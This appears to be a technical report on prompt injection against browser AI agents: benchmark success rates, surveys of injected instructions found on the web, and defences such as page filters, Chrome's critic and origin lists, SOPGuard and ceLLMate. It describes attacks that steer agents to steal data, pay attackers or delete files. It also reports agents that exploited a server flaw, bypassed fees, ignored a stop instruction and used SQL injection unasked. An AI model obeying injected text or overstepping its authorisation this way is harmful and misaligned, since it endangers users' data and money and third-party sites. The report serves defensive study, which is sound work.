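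Older results for Google's models were poor. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reported on an earlier Gray Swan benchmark in which attack success rates for models such as Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.1 reached 92%. The summary *Prompt Injection Robustness* reports that in a later round, which included Claude Mythos Preview, success rates against Gemini models reached 75.6% after 100 attempts. Because browsers such as Chrome add their own protections, these figures for models don't estimate the risk in Google's product.

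### Why the rates differ so much

The most obvious reason success rates differ is the strength of the attack. In SOPBench, optimising the attack alone raised its success rate against SeeAct with o3 from 42% to 84% on the same pair of sites. A benchmark made of old attacks may also become easy because developers have trained their models to recognise them. Anthropic warns that these fixed tests can give a false sense of security, and it stopped reporting one when its models were scoring close to the maximum.

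An adaptive attacker changes the attack after seeing it fail, but the term covers a wide range of methods. In Anthropic's coding test, the attacker learned on earlier models and applied what it learned to new ones. In its computer-use test, the attacker trained directly on the test cases. Anthropic also calls its browser test adaptive, but it describes the environments as a curated set that already contains the attacks and doesn't make clear how much the testers could revise those attacks after auto mode blocked them. The zeros would be more impressive if the testers had known about auto mode and had time to work around it.

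Anthropic points out that its tests are harsh in other ways. Real attackers usually don't know exactly what task the agent is doing, and repeated attempts make them more likely to be detected. The tests also use only environments where the agent sees the attack, which raises the success rate, since an agent in ordinary use might never scroll to a hostile comment.

The success rate of injected instructions can depend more on the task than on the model. VentureBeat reported that Claude Opus 4.6, without safeguards, resisted all 200 attempts in a limited coding environment. When it operated a graphical interface, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and the rate reached 78.6% by the 200th attempt.

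The software around the model may also affect how often injections succeed. *Prompt Injection Robustness* reports that injected instructions succeeded in 12.0% of single attempts against Claude Sonnet 4.6 in Anthropic's computer-use test with extended thinking. In SOPBench, the same model leaked data in 61% of its runs in the Comet browser. The tests differ too much to show that Comet made the model less safe, but they show that users can't assume a vendor's rate for a model applies in another company's browser.

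Finally, researchers count successes differently. A rate per attempt is the share of all attempts that succeeded, while a rate per scenario is the share of scenarios in which at least one attempt succeeded. For Opus 4.8 in the browser test without safeguards, the same data gave 31.5% per attempt and 63% per scenario. SOPBench counts only an exact match as a success, while WebTrap's broader measure counts any point at which the attack changed the agent's course, so the same agent could look safe under SOPBench's definition and compromised under WebTrap's.

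### What repeated attempts do to a low rate

A low rate for one attack can still mean a considerable risk over many. Let p be the probability that one attack succeeds. The probability that it fails is 1 − p, and the probability that n independent attacks all fail is (1 − p)^n. The probability of at least one success is therefore

1 − (1 − p)^n

For Opus 4.8 with auto mode, p is about 0.08%. The formula gives 1 − 0.9992^100, or about 7.7%, after 100 attacks and about 55% after 1,000.

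| Chance that one attack succeeds | At least one success in 10 attacks | In 100 attacks | In 1,000 attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.08% | 0.8% | 7.7% | 55% |
| 1% | 9.6% | 63% | More than 99.9% |
| 10% | 65% | More than 99.9% | More than 99.9% |

This is why Anthropic described even a 1% rate as a meaningful risk in November 2025. The estimate based on the 0.08% rate is very uncertain because that rate comes from a single success. Given the true rates compatible with that result, the chance of at least one success in 100 attacks could be anywhere from 0.2% to 35%.

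The formula also assumes that the attacks are independent, meaning that knowing the outcome of one does not help predict the next. The table checks this assumption against published data by comparing what the formula predicts from the single-attempt rate with what testers observed.

| Test | Single-attempt rate | Number of attempts | Predicted | Observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5, Gray Swan's earlier benchmark | 4.7% | 10 | 38% | 33.6% |
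| Opus 4.5, Gray Swan's earlier benchmark | 4.7% | 100 | 99% | 63% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Gray Swan's newer benchmark | 3.1% | 15 | 38% | 20.0% |
| Opus 4.8, browser, no safeguards | 31.5% | 10 | 98% | 63% |
| Opus 5, browser, no safeguards | 3.70% | 10 | 31% | 8.5% |
| Opus 5, computer use, no safeguards | 0.54% | 200 | 66% | 7% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1-Terminus, WebTrap on long GitLab tasks | 67% | 3 | 96% | 92% |

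The formula overestimates the risk in every row, sometimes by a large margin, because successes cluster. The computer-use test included 200 attempts against Opus 5 in each of 14 scenarios. About 15 of the 2,800 attempts succeeded, all in the same scenario, where the attacker had found a weakness and could use it repeatedly.

Repeated attempts break fewer scenarios when the successes are clustered in a few of them. Suppose an attacker tries 100 scenarios and the average success rate is 1%. If every attempt has a 1% chance of success, 100 attempts at each scenario will break about 63 of them. If instead the attack always works in one scenario and never works in the other 99, 100 attempts at each will break only one.

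Clustering therefore lowers the risk for most users but greatly raises it for a few. Someone whose agent regularly does the vulnerable task could lose data almost every time an attacker tries. Attempts may also not be independent, because attackers can learn from failures and improve their chances. An attacker who can test many versions of an injection on their own copy of a product will send only the one that works.

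The same reasoning applies across users, who often have the same product and model. An attack that works on one user will probably work on others with similar tasks. This correlation doesn't change the average number of victims, but it can make the number vary widely between attacks. If the true success rate is 0.08% and a million agents each read one attack, about 800 will follow it on average, but the number may be close to zero for one attack and many thousands for another.

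In these calculations, n is the number of attacks the agent reads, not the number of pages it visits. Most pages contain no attack, and an attack designed to steal email does nothing to an agent comparing hotel prices. Suppose, for illustration, that one page in 10,000 contained an attack as strong as those in Anthropic's test. An agent that visited 1,000 pages would then read 0.1 attacks on average. With a 0.08% success rate per attack, the user's risk would be about 0.008% rather than 55%.

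That calculation applies only to users who encounter attacks by chance. An attacker who targets a specific person can send them a hundred hostile emails, and an agent that summarises that person's inbox every morning will read those that get past the spam filter.

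## What has been observed outside the laboratory

Researchers who searched the public web for injected instructions found thousands of them. Most came from site owners who wanted to confuse or turn away automated visitors, and very few were meant to steal anything.

### How common injected instructions are

Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, searched about half of the October 2025 snapshot of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, for 3,963 phrases typical of prompt injection. Their sample covered 1.2 billion addresses on 24.8 million hosts. Because tutorials and news articles on the subject contain the same phrases, they sorted the matches into groups and reviewed them by hand, keeping 12,075 of the 27,860 matches.

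Those 12,075 instructions were on 9,676 pages, or about one page in 124,000. That is less than a tenth of the rate assumed earlier for illustration, one page in 10,000. Most of the instructions were also much weaker than the attacks in Anthropic's test. The pages belonged to only 285 hosts, because a site's operator often puts the same text on every page.

The researchers found another 3,312 instructions through Censys and Shodan, two search engines for internet-connected servers. They searched for known phrases, so the results add examples but don't show how common injections are.

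Site operators had placed 81% of the instructions in the Common Crawl sample on their own sites. Another 18% were in material that outsiders write and a platform displays, such as job advertisements and marketplace listings. Comments and other user posts accounted for only 220 instructions, or 1.8%. The attacks on Comet and Atlas both began with a comment on a social site, but Common Crawl leaves out most social media, so the low figure is weak evidence about the danger on those sites.

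Across all three sources, just over half of the instructions were in HTTP headers, fields that a server sends along with a page. These instructions were mainly meant for crawlers, programs that collect pages in bulk. Most browser agents never read headers, because headers are not part of the DOM and don't appear on the screen. The total therefore overstates how many instructions a browser agent would encounter on the same pages.

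### What the instructions try to do

Khodayari and colleagues sorted all 15,387 instructions by apparent aim. Some had more than one, so the shares add up to more than 100%.

| Apparent aim | Instructions | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Disrupt the AI system or spoil its output | 8,894 | 58% |
| Stop the reuse of copyrighted or personal material | 4,093 | 27% |
| Make an AI visitor reveal itself | 3,096 | 20% |
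| Replace the system's task, for no clear purpose | 2,632 | 17% |
| Promote a product, person or source | 1,521 | 10% |
| Extract confidential information | 13 | 0.08% |

Nearly all the disruptive instructions asked for useless output, such as a series of random numbers. A small group of 157 contained destructive commands, for example to delete a database. The 13 that sought confidential information were on ten pages. Nine of them asked for the AI system's own instructions and four for other secrets. Even if all ten pages came from Common Crawl, that would be one page in 120 million.

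Many of the other instructions are defensive. A site might add a line to its sign-up form telling any AI system to include a certain word in its answer, so that the site can recognise automated applicants. This is still an injection, and it may frustrate a user who asked an agent to fill in the form, but it doesn't steal the user's data.

The researchers also tested how often models followed the instructions when summarising pages, in 5,200 trials with 13 models. Smaller models followed them in up to 8% of trials when they received the page as plain text. When the format preserved the page's structure, the rate was between 0.2% and 1.1%. These rates are much lower than in the experiments with purpose-built attacks, perhaps because most of the instructions were crudely worded.

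In April 2026, Google reported on prompt injections it had found by scanning Common Crawl, whose monthly snapshots contain two to three billion pages each. It searched for known injection phrases, used Gemini to classify the intent of each match, and then had people check the results. Many of the instructions were pranks, such as telling an assistant to change its tone. Other site owners wanted to add context to AI summaries, promote their businesses or keep agents away. One site owner tried to send agents to a page that never finishes loading.

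Google found only a small number of instructions aimed at stealing data, and these were less sophisticated than the rest. Its example was a site owner's experiment. Some other sites contained instructions for assistants to delete every file on the user's computer, but Google thought these were unlikely to work. It saw no significant use of the more advanced techniques that security researchers had published in 2025.

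Between November 2025 and February 2026, the number of instructions Google classed as malicious rose by 32%. Google interprets this as growing interest among attackers and expects attacks to increase in scale and sophistication. It did not publish the counts, so the increase could be from 25 to 33 or from 2,500 to 3,300. The archive may also have collected different pages in different months. The rise is a reason to repeat the scan but weak evidence of a lasting trend.

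In March 2026, Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, published a more alarming account based on the company's own monitoring data. The most common aim was again to produce irrelevant output (28.6%), followed by destroying data (14.2%) and getting past AI content moderation (9.5%). Unit 42 describes 12 cases in detail but does not state how many pages it examined or how it selected them, so these percentages can't be used to estimate how common such attacks are on the web.

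Attempts at unauthorised transactions made up 6.2% of Unit 42's detections and matter most for browser agents. Attackers wrote one prompt to make agents send $5,000 through PayPal, and others to make them donate, pay for a subscription or buy running shoes. If the browser is logged in to a payment account, an agent might be able to carry out such an instruction just by clicking.

The most elaborate case was a page advertising "military glasses" with a fake discount and invented customer comments. It contained 24 injection attempts, hidden in different ways, to make an AI reviewer approve the advertisement. The page was clearly made for profit, but Unit 42 knew of no confirmed case in which such an attack had succeeded against an AI advertising reviewer in actual use.

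Unit 42, the threat research team at Palo Alto Networks, which sells products that detect these attacks, describes prompt injection on the web as "being actively weaponized". Its evidence indicates that people are publishing malicious instructions, but does not show that agents are obeying them. Unit 42 rates severity by what the attacker wants because it has little information about which techniques work. A short hidden comment telling an AI to delete its database therefore receives the highest rating, "critical".

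Its article begins with an instruction for AI agents to treat the examples as educational and not to follow them. This sensible precaution shows that not all instructions addressed to machines are attacks.

Forcepoint's *10 Indirect Prompt Injection Payloads Caught in the Wild* adds ten examples from live sites, including attempts to commit financial fraud and steal API keys. Forcepoint is another security vendor, and ten selected examples cannot show how common such attempts are.

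### No confirmed crime involving a script tool

Neither Google nor Palo Alto Networks reports a confirmed crime in which an attacker used a browser agent's JavaScript tool. The public evidence that criminals could exploit these tools still comes from researchers' demonstrations.

Surveys of web pages were unlikely to find a crime in which an injected instruction led an agent to run JavaScript. An instruction on a page shows what its author wanted, but proving a crime would also require evidence that an agent followed it and harmed someone. The instruction also wouldn't have to mention JavaScript, since an attacker could ask for a user's messages and the model might run a script as the quickest way to collect them.

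### Agents that misuse sites without an attacker

Agents can also harm the sites they visit without a prompt injection. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (9 October 2026) describes four kinds of behaviour: running commands on a server through a software flaw, submitting a sensitive form on a real site, getting around a token or fee that restricted access to data, and using link shorteners to avoid a page-fetching tool's limits. Some of the sites belonged to US government agencies.

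Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* describes several cases. Claude Mythos Preview received an error from a university's public analysis tool. It then found a program on the server that returned any file on request. It read the program's code, found a flaw and used it to run commands and finish its calculations. In another test, researchers told Claude Haiku 4.5 to stop before the final submission of a form. It submitted the form several times because it expected another confirmation page.

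None of the cases Search Engine Journal describes involved a script that Claude ran inside a web page. The university's program ran on its server, and submitting a form requires only clicks. The closest case involved a local government's property map, which sent working access tokens to every visitor's browser in a settings file. Claude Mythos 5 used the tokens to query the map's server directly. A script in the page could have made the same requests, but wasn't necessary. Anthropic left out details to protect the organisations, so its report is not good evidence that no case involved page scripts.

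Search Engine Journal reports that Anthropic attributes the behaviour in most of these cases to persistence, meaning that Claude worked around an obstacle instead of stopping. A filter for injected instructions would have found nothing, because Claude was pursuing the task it had been given. Restricting which forms or servers the agent may use could have prevented some of the actions, regardless of why Claude attempted them.

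Anthropic considers the real-world effects minimal. The Business Times' *Anthropic's Claude accessed Georgia state vote count data behind paywall* (2026) reported one such case on 25 October, in which Claude obtained aggregate voter counts without paying the state's fee or having a person's authorisation. The counts were public information, and Anthropic said Claude had not entered the voter registration system or changed any records.

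Anthropic has since cut off live internet access in all its internal evaluations. This protects other people's sites from its tests, but customers' agents still have to work on the live web.

Page scripts appear in hCaptcha's *Browser Agent Safety is an Afterthought for Vendors* (2025). In October 2025, the company's researchers gave five agents up to 20 abusive tasks each, such as testing lists of stolen card numbers or resetting another person's password. The agents were ChatGPT Atlas, Comet, Manus and the versions of Claude and Gemini that operate a computer. The testers posed as dishonest users and no outsider attacked the agents, so most of the bad behaviour was what the testers had asked for.

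hCaptcha reports that the agents completed 81 of 89 applicable tasks. The count is rough because hCaptcha credits Claude and Manus with completing every task, even though the same table lists several missing features for each. hCaptcha also reports few refusals and says that rewording the request or using a very basic trick overcame them.

There is less evidence on paywalls than the report's introduction suggests. It consists mainly of a tester's short note that Manus checked a site's programming interface and "injected JS scripts". The tester doesn't explain what the scripts did, but the note does show an agent using code in a page against the site's interests, where a person clicking through the site would have run into the paywall.

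Claude and Manus also logged in to accounts by putting data into cookies or the browser's local storage. Writing to local storage normally requires a script or developer tools, so this is further evidence that such access can let an agent log in to accounts. Atlas could not inject cookies or open developer tools, and Gemini tried to inject a cookie but had no tool for it. Atlas and Gemini were safer in this respect because they could not do it, whether or not their models would have refused.

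Comet went furthest beyond a tester's request. When asked to find hidden data, it used SQL injection without being told to. A user who makes a vague request may not know how the agent will carry it out, and the site's owner is not consulted.

hCaptcha sells CAPTCHAs and promotes them as effective against AI agents, so it benefits if site owners fear those agents. Its report ends by advertising its detection service. It quotes testers' notes but provides no full transcripts, and the products have changed considerably since October 2025. The individual examples are useful evidence of what agents could do then, but the totals are a poor guide to current products.

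hCaptcha also argues that the missing safeguards make it very likely that attackers will turn these agents against their own users. That doesn't follow directly. Refusing a user's harmful request and ignoring a stranger's instruction are different skills, and a model may be good at one and bad at the other.

### What these observations miss

Email is probably the largest gap in an archive of public pages. The attack on Claude in Chrome began with a message in the user's inbox. Such an archive also leaves out company documents, private chats and anything else behind a login, where a logged-in agent finds the most valuable data.

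These searches are more likely to find crude attacks. Khodayari and colleagues found that 99% of the instructions were direct attempts to replace the model's task, but they had searched for phrases that people use to do that. The attacks in WebTrap and *Mind the Web* looked like helpful steps in the user's task, so they would not need such phrases. Google acknowledges that its method may miss unusual wording. The finding that attackers are unsophisticated therefore applies mainly to those whose attacks are easy to find.

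Targeted attacks are even harder to observe. An attacker who wants one company's data can send a single email, or put instructions on a page for an afternoon and then remove them. Unit 42 also found instructions that a script assembled only after the page had loaded, so a search of the original HTML could miss them. A site could show instructions only to visitors that appear to be agents.

A successful attack may leave little for the user or the site to notice. The agent's vendor may have a record of what happened, but someone has to examine it to find the attack.

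Even an agent's developer can take weeks to discover what it has done. On 18 July 2026, during an Anthropic test, Claude Haiku 4.5 was working on example tasks on randomly chosen web pages when it sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved homicide. The police system marked the tip as spam. According to the police, Anthropic did not discover the tip until 28 September. An ordinary user who never looks at an agent's history would be even less likely to discover such an action.

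Ghaffary reported in *Anthropic's Claude AI carried out unintended actions on US govt websites* that the Trump administration now requires AI companies to notify affected parties of security incidents involving their models. If companies comply, the number of known incidents may rise even if agents behave no worse.

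## Defences that limit sites, data flows and code

Since a successful attack can go unnoticed for weeks, the most useful defences work before the agent acts. Some look for hostile text in a page. Others compare each action with the user's request, track where information came from, or limit the requests the browser may send. They were designed mainly for agents that click and type. None of the trials below tested an agent that writes its own JavaScript, so how well the defences handle such code has to be inferred from how each one works.

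### Filters that look for hostile text

A filter is a classifier that reads a page before the agent does and blocks the page if it seems to contain an injection. *BrowseSafe++* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) collected 38,675 pairs of pages and tested filters on 9,175 of them. The two pages in a pair are the same except that one contains an injected instruction, so a filter can't score well just by learning which kinds of page tend to be attacked. Several of the researchers work for Perplexity, which makes Comet.

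Most of the injections (32,187) came from live websites that a deployed browser agent had read between 1 September 2025 and 21 September 2026. The researchers kept the wording of each injection and rewrote the private material around it. To decide what counted as an injection, they asked three models twice each and kept a page if at least four of the six answers were yes.

About 43% of the injections in the collection were meant to trigger an unauthorised action, and 18% were meant to extract data. Khodayari and colleagues had found almost no attempts at data theft in Common Crawl, an archive of public web pages. Part of the difference is probably real, because this agent also read email and shared documents. But language models did much of the labelling, and the paper does not identify who wrote the injections, so some may have come from people testing the agent.

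By the end of 2025 the researchers had seen 481 combinations of attack type, position on the page and goal, and 133 new ones had appeared by September 2026. A filter trained on one year's attacks will therefore encounter unfamiliar ones the next year.

The researchers presented each page in four views: HTML, Markdown (a simple text format), an accessibility tree and a screenshot. They also trained their own small filters, called BrowseSafe-Guard, on part of the collection. The table gives results for two of the views, with the shares of missed attacks calculated from the published scores.

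| Filter | Attacks missed, HTML | Clean pages flagged, HTML | Attacks missed, accessibility tree | Clean pages flagged, accessibility tree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BrowseSafe-Guard | 2% | 1.4% | 8% | 5.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 3% | 14.3% | 4% | 13.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 2% | 21.0% | 3% | 19.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 1% | 25.3% | 1% | 27.6% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | About 20% | 4.0% | About 23% | 4.8% |

The general-purpose models either raised many false alarms or missed many attacks. BrowseSafe-Guard did better on HTML and cost about $0.18 per 1,000 pages, roughly a hundredth as much as the cheapest of the leading models. But it was trained on pages from the same collection as the test pages, which probably improved its results.

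Results on other pages have been worse. Wang and colleagues tried five filters on their SOPBench pages, and none kept both misses and false alarms low. An older BrowseSafe filter missed 41% to 64% of the hostile pages, depending on the site. WebSentinel missed at most 1% of them but flagged 6% to 44% of the clean pages.

Even a small false-alarm rate matters when attacks are rare. If one page in 124,000 contained an injection, as in Khodayari and colleagues' sample, a filter that wrongly flagged 1.35% of clean pages would raise nearly 1,700 false alarms for every real injection. In practice, a browser agent's filter could raise far fewer false alarms per injection, since agents may encounter injections more often and the clean pages in the benchmark are not typical of the web.

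A model can also recognise an injection and still follow it. Chen and colleagues gave 15 models a task on each attacked page and separately asked them to classify the page. In 74% of the cases where a model followed an injection, it also flagged the injection as an attack when classifying the page. Opus 5.5 both flagged and followed the injection on about 16% of pages, and GPT-6 Astra did so on 1.6%. The judge counted any movement towards the injected instruction, even an unsuccessful one, so these figures are not comparable with Anthropic's attack success rates. The results are still a good reason to run the filter as a separate step that can stop the agent.

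The most important test let the attacker adapt. The original injections succeeded against Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite in only 4% of 1,024 tasks. When other models could rewrite each injection up to 64 times, using feedback from the agent's failures, the success rate rose to 93.55%. Putting the BrowseSafe-Guard filter in front of the agent reduced it to 84.18%. The filter made more difference after eight attempts, when the rate was 60% with it and 79% without it.

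The filter also blocked 6.9% of the clean pages in this test, and the share of ordinary tasks the agent completed fell from 97.85% to 91.21%. The filter is useful against attackers who reuse old text or have few chances to experiment, but it offers weak protection against those who can practise on a copy of the product.

### Chrome's critic and its lists of sites

Google designed Chrome's agent on the assumption that some injections would get through. *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome* (Parker, 2025) describes several checks around the planner, the model that reads pages and proposes actions. One check is a classifier that examines every page while the planner works. The others limit what a misled planner can do.

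The User Alignment Critic is a second model that approves or rejects each proposed action. It receives the user's goal and a description of the action, but no unfiltered page content, so text on a hostile page cannot reach it directly. If the user asked the agent to put a T-shirt in a basket, the critic should approve a click on the basket button and reject a change to the account's email address. After a rejection the planner tries again, and after repeated failures it can hand control back to the user.

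Keeping page content from the critic also makes some attacks harder to recognise. For example, if a user asks the agent to answer a supplier's email, an injected instruction could change the bank details in the reply. Sending a reply fits the request, and the critic may be unable to detect that the details are wrong. This example is an inference from the design. Parker acknowledges that the critic has less context than the planner.

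Chrome's design also includes two lists of origins for each task. The agent may read from origins on the read-only list, and may read, click and type on those on the read-writable list. If a user wants a recipe's ingredients added to a shopping basket, the recipe site belongs on the first list and the grocer's site on the second. A function that does not receive page content decides which origins are relevant. If an advertisement in a frame comes from an origin on neither list, the model should never receive it.

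These lists would have been a good defence against the attack on Comet that began with a Reddit comment. The agent did not need Gmail to summarise a Reddit post, so it should not have been able to open Gmail. The lists would give less protection when the user has asked the agent to manage a mailbox, because the private messages and the hostile one share an origin.

Web addresses need a separate check, because an agent can leak data by opening an address that contains it. Chrome restricts the addresses its model generates to known, public ones. It also asks the user before the agent visits sites on a fixed list of sensitive ones, such as banks. Before a purchase or a message, the agent "will try to pause", which is a weaker promise.

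Google had not yet built all of this in December 2025. Parker says the first release used a simpler system that tracked only the read-writable list. This probably explains why Gemini read a frame from another origin when Roesner and Kohlbrenner tested it a few weeks later.

The current status of the read-only list is unclear. In June 2026, Chromium's source code included switches for checks that run when the agent moves to a new origin. One switch runs the check but only records the result, and a switch's presence in the code does not show whether Google has turned it on for users. In *Future Mode Part 2*, an official account from August, Berschadski (2026) states that Chrome limits the agent to origins relevant to its task, but does not mention separate lists for reading and writing. The account therefore doesn't establish that Chrome now hides unrelated frames from the model.

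Google's *Mirror Dimension for Agents* describes the private imitation of the web on which the company tests these protections. The agent visits what looks like a real address, but a local server supplies an artificial site. Engineers can plant injections in text, images, accessibility labels or WebMCP tools at any stage of a task. The disguise matters because a model that suspects a test may behave differently. According to Mediasat's *Google built an isolated internet to test Chrome’s AI agents* (2026), the engineers used to select each attack through the page's address, and models often noticed.

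Mediasat reports that the automated system produces more than 1,000 attack variants a day for each engineer, compared with a few dozen by hand. Neither Parker nor Berschadski gives an attack success rate for Chrome with and without the critic or the lists, so outsiders can't tell how much each protection contributes. There is also no public figure for how many tasks these protections interrupt, though Google said in December that it would adjust the lists to reduce unnecessary friction.

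### SOPGuard and the origin of each piece of data

SOPGuard, which Wang and colleagues built into BrowserOS, lets the agent visit several sites but checks the data it carries between them. SOPGuard keeps a database alongside the agent's interaction history. Each entry contains an identifier, a piece of data, the origins the data came from, and the identifiers of any earlier entries used to produce it.

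Suppose a user asks the agent to check an order at a shop and then to answer a question on a forum. A hostile comment on the forum tells the agent to include the user's delivery address in its answer. SOPGuard would handle the transfer in four steps:

1. **Labelling.** The agent reads the order page. SOPGuard stores the text as entry 1 and labels it with the shop's origin. When the agent opens the forum, SOPGuard stores that page as entry 2, with the forum's origin.
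2. **Propagation.** The agent tells the user, "Your order is going to 8 Mill Lane." SOPGuard asks the agent's model which earlier entries this sentence depends on. The model answers entry 1, so the new entry 3 also gets the shop's label.
3. **Detection.** The agent follows the comment and tries to type "8 Mill Lane" into the forum. SOPGuard looks for the text in its database and, if there is no match, asks the model again where it came from. The text has the shop's label but the destination is the forum.
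4. **Confirmation.** SOPGuard pauses the action and shows the user a warning that names both origins. The agent types the address only if the user approves.

In general, a new piece of data gets every label belonging to the entries it depends on. If O₁, O₂ and so on are the label sets of those entries, the label set of the new piece is

O = O₁ ∪ O₂ ∪ …

SOPGuard pauses the action if O contains any origin other than the destination's. An answer that depended only on the forum's own text would go through without a prompt.

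The difficult part is deciding which sites' data each piece of the agent's writing depends on. Wang and colleagues let the model decide, because labelling everything it writes with every site it has visited, though safer, would trigger a warning on an ordinary forum reply if the agent had looked at a shop earlier. They compared the model's labels with those of human annotators, using data from up to ten origins. GPT-5.4 and o3 scored at least 0.955 on average, where 1 means that the two sets of labels match exactly. The smaller GPT-5.4-mini was less accurate.

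On SOPBench, SOPGuard reduced the rate of violations to 0.00, both with and without an attacker. Tasks took 2.07% to 5.79% longer, depending on the model and the set of tasks. The share of ordinary tasks completed did not fall by a statistically significant amount, but each test was run only five times, so a small drop could have gone undetected. The extra questions to the model also cost money.

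The researchers did not count a transfer as a violation if the user approved it, so the result of zero violations does not show whether people would refuse the right requests. The guard also depends on a model that reads hostile pages. When the researchers optimised injections to mislead the labelling as well as the agent, violations rose slightly, though the attacker needed many more attempts.

SOPGuard should catch the transfer of a login code from Gmail to Reddit in the attack on Comet, because the two sites have different origins. It would not catch an agent forwarding private mail to an attacker from within the mail page, because the text would start and finish in the same origin. These are inferences from the rules above. *SPIDES* (2026) also applies information-flow control (tracking data and restricting where it may go) to browser agents.

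### ceLLMate and rules written by the site

An agent can easily get around a block on individual actions. When Meng, Feng and colleagues (*ceLLMate*, 2025) stopped a Browser Use agent from navigating directly to a site, it searched for the site on DuckDuckGo and clicked on the result. Their system instead checks the requests that the browser sends to a site's server, because almost any action with a lasting effect has to produce one.

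An outsider may not be able to tell a request that opens a shopping basket from one that pays for its contents. ceLLMate therefore relies on an agent sitemap, a file in which the site's developers match requests to named actions. The researchers' examples for Amazon are `ViewCart`, `UpdateCart` and `PlaceOrder`. The developers or another trusted party then write policies that allow an action, forbid it, or allow it on a condition, such as a total below a chosen amount.

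When a user asks the agent to buy a coffee maker on Amazon for at most $50, a language model selects the smallest suitable set of policies and fills in the price limit. The model receives only the user's request and the policies, so a hostile product review can't influence the selection. The user confirms the policies, which then stay fixed for the task. If an injected instruction later leads the agent to a coffee maker that costs more than $50, the browser refuses the order. A counter can also stop the agent from placing two orders of $49 each.

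The researchers tested how well three leading models chose policies for 209 tasks in shopping, travel and software development. The models chose correctly in 94% to 100% of tasks, depending on the model and category. Their mistakes included confusing a wish list with a shopping basket and granting permissions that a task did not need. The models were less reliable at filling in limits and quantities for shopping tasks, getting both right in 81% to 97% of the cases tested.

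The researchers tested ceLLMate's enforcement with 12 programs that behaved like an agent already under an attacker's control. Each pursued a different goal on GitLab, such as deleting a project or giving the attacker access to it. ceLLMate blocked all 12. This is good evidence that it works when a policy forbids an action, without relying on a model to resist the attack. But the test covered only one site and two ordinary tasks, commenting on an issue and voting for it.

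The system cannot prevent misuse of actions the policy allows, so an agent with permission to comment could still publish a secret in a comment. The researchers found that pages took 7.25% to 15% longer to load, but most of this delay would be hard to notice beside the time a model spends deciding what to do. The need to make specific requests is a bigger drawback for users. The request "Buy a coffee maker" gives the agent no access at all, because it does not name a shop.

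The main objection to ceLLMate is that somebody has to write every sitemap correctly and keep it up to date. The researchers wrote a 51-entry sitemap for GitLab by hand. If a sitemap omits a dangerous request or describes it wrongly, ceLLMate gives no more protection against that request than an ordinary browser. A site redesign can create such a gap without anyone noticing.

Meng and colleagues reply that developers already maintain similar files, such as content security policies, and have reason to protect their users. Companies or volunteer groups could also write rules for sites whose developers do not. A sitemap's author can include false information, as with WebMCP's hints, but that matters less here because the system is meant to protect trusted sites from strangers who post on them.

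The reply is reasonable for banks and large shops, which have security teams, but weaker for the rest of the web. The researchers themselves doubt that sites will soon offer tools for agents, noting that most sites took about two decades to adopt encrypted connections. The same doubt applies to sitemaps. Shopify has since turned on WebMCP for all its shops, which suggests that a large platform could also supply sitemaps for many small sites.

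### When the action is a block of code

A click has one immediate target, whereas a script can do many things before the agent's model receives anything back. The table compares what each defence could act on in each case. The right-hand column is inferred from the defences' designs because the original evaluations did not include agent-injected JavaScript.

| Defence | When the agent clicks or types | When the agent runs a script |
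|---|---|---|
| Page filter | Receives the page before the agent acts | Receives the same page, but material the script fetches only if the executor filters the result too |
| Chrome's critic | Receives a description of one action | Would receive either a vague description or the code itself |
| Chrome's lists of origins | Cover the page where the agent acts | Cover that page, but not necessarily the servers the script contacts |
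| SOPGuard | Checks the text and its destination | Has no record of data that the script reads and sends by itself |
| ceLLMate | Checks the resulting requests | Checks the same requests, except those sent through WebSockets |

A description such as "run a script on the mail page" gives the critic almost no basis for judging whether the action serves the user. The code itself would reveal more, but the planner wrote it after reading untrusted content. A comment or other text in the code could therefore carry the attacker's instructions to the critic, a model that Google has deliberately kept away from them.

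A program could remove comments and text from the code before the critic reads it, but this would also remove much of what the critic needs to understand the code. Even a critic that resisted manipulation would not see code that the script loads from a server, which Zenity exploited in Claude in Chrome. Rejecting every script that loads code or sends requests would be more reliable, but the executor could do that without a critic.

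The question is still hypothetical for Chrome itself, because Parker does not mention code as an action, and Roesner and Kohlbrenner could not get Gemini to run new JavaScript. But it matters for products such as Claude in Chrome, which has both a script tool and a classifier that checks actions.

SOPGuard fails more completely, because its database contains only data that has passed through the agent. In BrowserOS, the researchers' checks run when the agent uses text-entry tools such as `fill` and `type_at`. If a script in a mail page collects 100 messages and sends them to an outside server, the messages never enter the database and no text-entry tool runs, so SOPGuard would have nothing to compare.

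Developers could extend it to treat every script as an attempt to write. That would catch a script containing an address the agent had read on another site, because the address would appear in the code, but it would still miss data the script collects itself. To track that data, the browser would have to label values inside its JavaScript engine and check those labels whenever a request leaves the page, which is a much larger change than the researchers made.

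ceLLMate is the best placed of the four because it doesn't need to understand the code. A request to delete a project looks the same whether a button or a script produced it. In the mailbox example, a policy that allowed reading but not sending would block a script that tried to forward messages. The default rule against unrelated sites should also stop the script from sending them to the attacker's server.

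ceLLMate does not check WebSockets, which many sites use to keep a connection open and carry a stream of messages. Some of its conditions depend on data from the page. In the Amazon example, it reads the basket's total from the DOM, where a script could change the displayed total before placing the order. A site could avoid this by checking the amount on its server. The researchers also assume that the agent has no developer tools, so their results do not cover an agent with unrestricted access to Chrome's debugging interface.

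None of these defences is much use if an attacker can forge the user's request, because the critic and ceLLMate both judge the agent's actions against that request. The defences therefore depend on the checks on internal messages that Lee and colleagues recommend.

### Restricting what the agent's code can do

Judging a script before it runs is hard, so developers may do better to limit what the tool can do. The options in the table address different parts of the problem. None of the trials above compared these restrictions, so the assessments are inferences from how browsers work and from the demonstrated attacks.

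| Restriction | What it prevents | What an attacker could still do | Usefulness lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| No script tool | Bulk copying and hidden requests by the agent's code | Steer the agent's clicks and typing | Speed on long tables, and some pages whose controls the agent cannot operate |
| Isolated world | A hostile page replacing functions that the code calls | Use the code to read the page and act in the user's session | Access to the page's own variables |
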